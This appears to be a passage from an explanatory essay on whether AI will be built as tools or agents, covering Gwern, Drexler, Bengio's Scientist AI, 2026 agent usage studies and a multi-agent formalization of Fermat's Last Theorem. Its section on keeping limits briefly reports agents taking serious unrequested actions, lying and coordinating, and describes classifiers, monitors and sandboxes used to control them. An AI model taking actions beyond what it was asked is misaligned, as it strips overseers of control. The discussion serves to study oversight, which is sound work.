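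- People might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to use the institute's safety theory either.

The last reply is a fair criticism of the institute, but it concedes that competition could lead people to build agents even if tools are possible.

Language models support Karnofsky's point that the two steps can be separated. A model produces text, and nothing happens if nobody acts on it. But a command to delete a file is also text, so a short program that runs whatever commands the model writes turns the same model into an agent. Developers can make a tool by leaving out the last step, but anyone with access to the model can easily add it.

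### Why agents might win

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is economic. People use a map to get somewhere, and would often rather not drive at all. Having a person approve every step also slows the work, which matters more as the machine gets faster.

Suppose a program takes 50 minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the person would save a sixth of the time. If the program became 100 times faster, it would need half a minute, and removing the person would make the whole process 21 times as fast.

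People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. According to Gwern, from about 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses what to read, how long to compute and which experiment to try next. In a trial of five drugs, for example, researchers who assign equal numbers of patients to each will waste many on drugs that are clearly failing. They can learn more from the same number of patients by adjusting the assignments as results come in. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it should never do worse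 than a tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

This argument supports some kinds of action much better than others. A system can choose which paper to read next without permission to send emails or spend money. Karnofsky also allowed tools to take a safe set of simple actions to gather data. Gwern's economic argument is the stronger reason to expect systems with wide powers, because many customers want somebody else to do the work.

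### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, doubted that general intelligence had to come as a single agent. He described it as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task. One service would develop new ones, so the collection as a whole could learn to do almost anything. Some services, such as a self-driving car, would be agents, but agents would be one product among many.

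Translation is a bounded task that can use unbounded knowledge. A translator of technical and literary books benefits from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, and a machine could have more knowledge of all three than any person. Its task would still be to turn one text into another. Drexler saw no reason for such a system to make plans about the world, however much knowledge it had.

Drexler also separated developing a system from using it. A translation service doesn't need the ability to redesign itself, because other services can build and test its replacement. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. He concluded that people would have little incentive to build risky agents that rewrite themselves, since the services could already supply whatever such agents offered.

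After language models succeeded, Drexler still thought his account described the industry well, but he revised part of it. He had expected specialised systems to supply specialised services, whereas one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services. He conceded that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He also noted that a model with no goals of its own can easily play the role of an agent with goals.

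### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain the world, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Bengio founded LawZero in June 2025 to build it.

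*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the central component, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. Its training data would record most sources as claims, such as "a blogger wrote that this drug works" instead of "this drug works", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it. Training would also never reward a prediction based on what happened after someone acted on it. It therefore would not reinforce flattery, which a model may learn when developers reward it for pleasing users.

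Separate code would decide whether to release an answer. It would compare the predicted odds of harm if the system answers and if it stays silent. If the chance of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of about ten. The design uses the natural logarithm of this ratio, here about 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 2 would withhold the answer.

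Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They argue that a predictor could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors, that predictors with such errors are extremely rare among all possible ones, and that nothing in training would favour them. The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents that contain the predictor. The method also depends on a procedure for turning raw text into labelled claims, which exists only as a list of requirements.

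The design partly addresses Gwern's point about intelligence. The predictor can propose intermediate statements, such as a sketch of a proof, that would help it judge a question, so it has some choice over what to compute. Separate code, which people can inspect, would handle web searches and other actions. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match an agent on difficult work.

LawZero, the best-known project to build a non-agentic AI, expects agents to be widespread. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They will initially monitor agents such as Claude and Gemini and block actions that seem too dangerous. LawZero's researchers are also working on agentic extensions, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

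### How people used models in 2026

By 2026 many programmers were giving models goals and letting them work out the steps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. In a typical session the user gave about four instructions. Each led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100.

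These figures describe one company's product, and a language model classified the decisions by reading the transcripts. They also leave out sessions that ran with no person taking part, which make up a substantial share of use, so they probably understate how much agents do alone. Still, in the sessions they cover, people mostly chose the goals and the software mostly decided how to reach them, which makes it neither Karnofsky's tool nor a fully independent agent.

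Agents working in teams were less common. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) advised in January that single agents could handle most business processes. But teams had already completed some large projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The 100,000-line compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, and it could compile the Linux operating system's kernel.

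Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described true multi-agent systems as still in their infancy. Agents worked together efficiently when they could treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results. They did worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This somewhat supports Drexler, since the arrangement that worked resembles a set of bounded services.

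### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The most detailed record of a team of agents at work comes from a mathematical project in August 2026. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which runs to 129 pages, in 1995. Mathematicians later began translating it into Lean and expected the work to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents, under the researcher Tianyi Peng, completed a Lean version in 11 days.

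The first attempts failed because each agent lost track of what the others had done. Peng's group at Columbia University had built a platform called Prove2Me, which links each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Once the agents moved to the platform, any agent could split a hard statement into parts, and the others could look up which parts were ready to work on.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* recounts the project day by day. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's argument, and the second agent dropped its planned route. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a step estimated to take a few days depended on a theorem expected to take months. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that evening.

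People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For instance, Peng told the agents to get Mazur's theorem done soon. But the only mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents stated and proved about 29,500 theorems on the way to it.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) repeated the project with a newer model and no researcher steering it.

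| | August run | Later run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents produced | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | About 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| How the agents organised the work | Prove2Me, with occasional comments from people | A general-purpose database, with one lead agent and 999 helpers |

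Martin and colleagues gave the later team 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the proof and 47 smaller results that the August run had already proved. Because of this head start, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the newer model or the larger team.

Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same translation, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did*. The theorem was already known, and the agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument. They worked with great independence but added no important new theorem. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, a specialist steered Claude towards a result that nobody had proved. A system can evidently act for days without going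 beyond human knowledge, and it can help people go beyond that knowledge while they stay closely involved.

### Keeping limits on agents

In 2026 some agents took serious actions that nobody had asked for, as Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Developers have responded partly with limits that keep some of the safety of a tool. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. An automatic classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. Software approved the agents' actions because no person could have kept up, as one would expect from Gwern's economic argument.

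Such limits do not make the system a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it still acts. People can set boundaries and stop it, but they no longer decide each step.

### Deciding without being able to follow

The user of a pure tool keeps control of the decision only if they can judge the tool's advice. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a tool's summary may leave out the one drawback its user would care about. People also check a system's advice less as they come to trust it. Google Maps doesn't control any cars, but if thousands of drivers follow its routes without thinking, it changes traffic across a whole city.

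A person doesn't need to follow every step to judge a result. Anthropic's study of programming gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows which rules a bookkeeping script must obey, and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for those in them. Knowledge of the task made more difference. Across all sessions, novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. A model rated both expertise and success, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that users can direct work they couldn't do themselves if they know what a good result looks like.

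The Fermat proof is an extreme case. Reading its 13 million lines at one line a second would take 150 days without sleep. But Peng could read the one-line statement and rely on Lean to check the proof, so he had good reason to accept the result. Mathematicians can accept the unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way.

Most important decisions can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. Suppose a system recommends that a government restructure its pension scheme, for reasons the government's best economists can't follow, and the effects will take 30 years to appear. A minister who always accepts such advice has left the decision to the system, despite signing the order. But rejecting some of it on a hunch may lead to worse results, as it eventually did when human partners in advanced chess overruled their engines.

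The limits on what a system understands and on what it may do depend on each other. If machines only recombine what people know, specialists can usually understand their advice, and human approval is a real check. If machines come to understand far more than people do, a tool could end up making the decisions without anyone changing its design. A second system could review the advice, as LawZero intends, but then people would have to trust that system. People could also test the advice on a small scale first, in one town or with 50 patients, where they would only need to recognise a good outcome. That works for decisions that people can test quickly and reverse, but not for decisions such as pension reform.
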